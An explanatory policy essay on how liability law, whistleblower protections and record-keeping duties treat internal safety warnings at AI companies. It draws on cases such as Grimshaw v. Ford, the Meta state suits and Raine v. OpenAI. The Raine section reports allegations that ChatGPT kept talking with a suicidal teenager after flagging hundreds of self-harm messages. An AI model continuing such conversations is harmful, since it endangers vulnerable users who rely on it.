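Congress has passed no law that replaces these state rules. In September 2026, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A separate Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A bipartisan House draft would override them for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but it is unclear what they would do about AI (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

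The White House has preferred voluntary arrangements. Under its framework for models with advanced hacking ability, it asks developers for up to 30 days' access before release but does not require a licence. In September the leaders of six companies signed an accord with President Trump in which they promised internal controls and independent auditors.

Federal agencies still have some power under existing law. A Commerce Department directive forced Anthropic to take its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline earlier in 2026. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about AI security incidents, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). A regulator can use such subpoenas to obtain internal warnings even if nobody has sued.

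### Which employees the law protects

The engineer who noticed the untested configuration might have little protection. SB 53's special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. She would also need reasonable cause to believe either that the company had broken SB 53 or that its activities posed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the configuration could hurt a few customers but not dozens of people at once, she would have to rely on a breach of SB 53, such as the company's failure to test every configuration after promising to do so in its framework.

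Her protection also depends on whom she tells. SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, her superiors, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. That list does not include journalists or outside assessors, even a METR assessor working in the same office. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics of the bill had sought.

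The protection is fairly strong for those who qualify. An employee who sues must prove that her report contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share the reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter.

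Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower laws miss many AI risks, because they protect people who report illegal conduct, and much dangerous conduct is still legal. They cite Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked losing nearly $2 million in equity because he would not sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Federal proposals to protect AI whistleblowers were still pending when they wrote in August.

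A general law can sometimes protect whistleblowers better than an AI-specific one. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's labour law already protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger is not catastrophic or illegal. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it requires employers to prove that any penalty an employee suffers after a protected report was not retaliation. The directive would not help someone whose company had created a danger without breaking the Act.

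### How a warning becomes evidence

A person harmed by an AI system can sue under ordinary liability law, which does not depend on SB 53 or the AI Act. The details vary between US states, but an internal warning can help with each of the three main kinds of claim:

| Claim | What the injured person has to prove | What an internal warning can show |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed them reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused their harm | The company could foresee the harm |
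| Product liability | The product had a defect, such as an unsafe design or a missing warning to users, that caused their harm | A safer design was available, or the company knew of a danger it did not mention |
| Punitive damages, on top of compensation | The company behaved outrageously, for example by consciously disregarding people's safety | Executives knew of the danger and went ahead |

Negligence depends on what a reasonable company would have done, which may be more than its competitors do. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Few tugs had one, but the court still found the tug's equipment inadequate, since a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. Judge Learned Hand, who wrote that decision, later put the idea as a formula. A company is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden B is less than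 the probability of harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L:

B < P × L

In the invented example from earlier, the chance that the system was unsafe was 2.2% after it passed its tests. Suppose releasing an unsafe system would cause $50 million of harm, and a delay that prevented the harm would cost $3 million. The expected harm is $1.1 million, less than the cost of the delay, so the company can reasonably release the system. Once the engineer reports the strange behaviour, the chance rises to 11.7% and the expected harm to about $5.9 million. Releasing the system is now negligent, although the system has not changed.

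Juries seldom do this arithmetic. A warning does not settle the case by itself, and it has to concern the danger that caused the harm. A tester's remark that a model "felt" off would prove little about a specific injury. The engineer's report about the untested configuration is more useful to an injured customer, because it shows that the company knew it had no evidence that the configuration was safe and could have obtained some.

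If the company responded to the warning by testing the configuration for two weeks and recording why it accepted the remaining risk, that record is evidence of reasonable care and can help its defence. It helps less against a claim that the design was defective, because in many states a careful company can still be liable for a defective product.

US courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead. In Europe a new product liability directive expressly includes software, and it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

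The best-known American case about a known danger is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*. In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The driver died and a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was badly burned. The evidence showed that Ford's crash tests had revealed the weakness of the fuel system, that inexpensive changes would have made it safer, and that managers had gone ahead with the car. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. An appeals court upheld the reduced award in 1981.

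California now requires clear and convincing evidence for punitive damages. A company is liable for them only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the misconduct, approved it or knowingly let it happen. So it matters in court who received a warning. If a middle manager hid an engineer's report, the company might have to compensate an injured customer but not pay punitive damages. It could owe both if the chief executive received the report and dismissed it.

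### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. That August, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court in San Francisco. Their claims include negligence, defective design and failure to warn.

The parents allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content and that nothing stopped the conversations. They also allege that OpenAI rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o, the model he used. In October 2025 they amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules on conversations about suicide in May 2024 and again in February 2025.

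OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had broken its terms of use by bypassing its safeguards, and that he had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT. No jury had yet heard either side's evidence, so both accounts of what caused his death were untested.

If the parents can prove their allegations, the flags would support the claim of defective design, because they suggest that OpenAI could have built a product that responded to danger it was already detecting. But a score that software assigns to a message does not prove that any executive knew about Adam. The alleged rule changes would better support a claim for punitive damages, because people at OpenAI would have had to decide on them. The parents would still have to prove what those people knew about the danger.

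### The state cases against Meta

Two of the states' cases against Meta had produced major results by the end of August 2026. In New Mexico's case, which made public the messages about AI companions, a jury decided in March that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal. The verdict concerned Facebook and Instagram and what Meta had told the public about their safety. The jury did not decide whether Mark Zuckerberg had wrongly overruled his staff about the companions.

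The larger case began in 2023, when 29 states sued Meta together. They alleged that the company had deliberately designed features that addict children, hidden the harm from the public and collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took their claims to trial in Oakland on 18 August 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, reported that the head of Instagram had started to testify and that jurors were expected to hear from Zuckerberg.

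They never did, because 52 attorneys general announced a settlement on 26 August. Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, limit how teenagers use its platforms and accept an independent auditor. It denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. The judge approved the deal the same day.

The payment is about one month of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. A settlement that large suggests that Meta saw a serious risk in continuing the trial, but companies also settle to avoid years of litigation and bad publicity. The settlement brought stricter rules for teenagers sooner than a verdict and appeals would have, but it also meant that no jury decided in that case what Meta's leaders knew.

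### The incentive not to write things down

Company lawyers learn from these cases that an employee's memo can be very expensive. The obvious advice to staff is to raise concerns by telephone, or copy in a lawyer so the company can claim attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice out of court.

In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, wrote that he was taken aback by how far the company went to avoid leaving a paper trail. Google had trained employees to avoid certain words and had let most internal chats be deleted automatically. That was an antitrust case, but the same practices would also remove warnings about safety.

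In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to remove or limit findings about harm to teenagers to reduce the company's liability. She ruled that Meta could not use privilege to withhold the relevant documents. The ruling did not decide whether Meta had harmed anyone, and Meta denied deleting any findings. A judge in Oakland also raised concerns about how Meta was handling privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

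Honest risk analysis can also look bad to a jury. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors tended to punish a company more heavily if it had carefully weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save. A company that had never considered the trade-off could receive a lighter punishment.

Whether silence actually pays depends on what a company does with its warnings. Suppose staff notice ten real faults, and each one left unfixed costs the company $20 million in court, or $50 million if a written warning turns up. A careful company fixes nine of the ten if people write them down, because they reach the right person, but only five if people merely mention them. A careless company fixes five either way. Leaving aside the cost of the repairs, the results are:

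| Company | Warnings in writing | Warnings only spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 unfixed fault, $50 million | 5 unfixed faults, $100 million |
| Careless | 5 unfixed faults, $250 million | 5 unfixed faults, $100 million |

Putting warnings in writing saves the careful company $50 million and costs the careless one $150 million. With these numbers, a company gains from written warnings only if it fixes more than eight of the ten. The incentive to avoid writing them is therefore strongest at the companies whose records outsiders most need to see. It could also affect a careful company if its lawyers worry about the records becoming court exhibits and don't count the accidents that good records prevent.

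### A duty to keep records

The most direct remedy is to require developers to record serious warnings, the reply to each, and the reason for any override. Kierans and colleagues recommend comprehensive documentation of safety decisions. They argue that it makes oversight possible and also lowers the liability of responsible developers, like the careful company in the example. They cite research on the nuclear industry in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good governance records can significantly reduce liability.

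SB 53 requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the unredacted information for five years, but it does not require the developer to record or answer an engineer's objection.

One objection to requiring staff to put safety concerns in writing is that they could record the trivial ones and only talk about the serious ones. A small fine would not prevent this. In the example, a written warning raises the cost of an unfixed fault by $30 million, so a $1 million penalty for a missing record would hardly affect a careless company's decision whether to write the warning down.

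Courts could hold missing safety records against the company. Under the EU's new product liability directive, a court presumes that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose evidence when ordered to, though the company can still try to prove otherwise. A similar presumption for missing safety records would remove most of the incentive to keep warnings out of the record. It might be unfair to a small developer that kept poor records through inexperience, so a legislature could limit it to large companies and serious warnings. A court would also need some sign that a warning had existed, such as a witness or a monitoring log.

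### Protected reports

Another approach is to promise that some reports will not be used against the people or companies that make them. A US law of 2005 lets hospitals send analyses of medical errors to patient safety organisations and generally keeps those analyses out of lawsuits. The patient's medical record remains available to the court. A similar law could let AI developers share what they learned from a near miss while keeping test results, logs and the original warning available to injured people.

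Victims' lawyers would object that companies will put as much as possible into the protected file. An engineer's email might become part of a "safety analysis" once someone forwards it to the right address. The protection would therefore have to cover only documents created for the shared system, and courts would spend time deciding which documents qualify. AI adds another difficulty, because the analysis may be the only explanation of what a log of millions of model actions means.

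Protecting the employee who reports avoids this problem, since it hides nothing from the court. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), recommended clear whistleblower protections, legal safe harbours for outside evaluators and a system for reporting harmful events. Companies reasonably worry that broad protection will expose trade secrets or shield underperforming employees from dismissal. California responded by limiting who can receive protected reports and leaving companies free to discipline people for unrelated conduct. Extending the protection to all staff, and to reports of any serious danger to the public, would keep both limits and cover the engineer.

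### Credit for acting on findings

The law could also reward companies that act to fix problems. US federal courts already do this for repairs made after an accident. An injured person generally cannot use such a repair to prove that the company had been negligent or the product defective. Without that rule, a company might leave a fault in place for fear that fixing it would be taken as an admission. The rule does not protect a company that found a problem before anyone was hurt and chose a partial fix.

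Kierans and colleagues go further and propose capping the liability of developers that obtain certification. Their model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped what the US nuclear industry would have to pay after an accident. They acknowledge the main drawback, that a cap does not limit the harm. If an accident costs $100 billion and the cap is $20 billion, victims or taxpayers bear the other $80 billion, and the developer has less reason to prevent the largest disasters.

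A narrower credit would reduce only punitive damages or regulatory fines, not compensation to the injured person, when a developer could show that it had competently investigated a warning and acted on the result. Developers might try to earn the credit with easy repairs, so a court would have to examine how the developer treated the warning at issue rather than how many others it had resolved.

Acting on warnings can also create legal trouble. After several AI companies backed a slower pace of development in September 2026, four subscribers to their chatbots filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of breaking antitrust law by coordinating the slowdown. A developer that delays a model because of its own test results does not face that objection. If safety requires several developers to wait together, they may need a government to authorise the delay.
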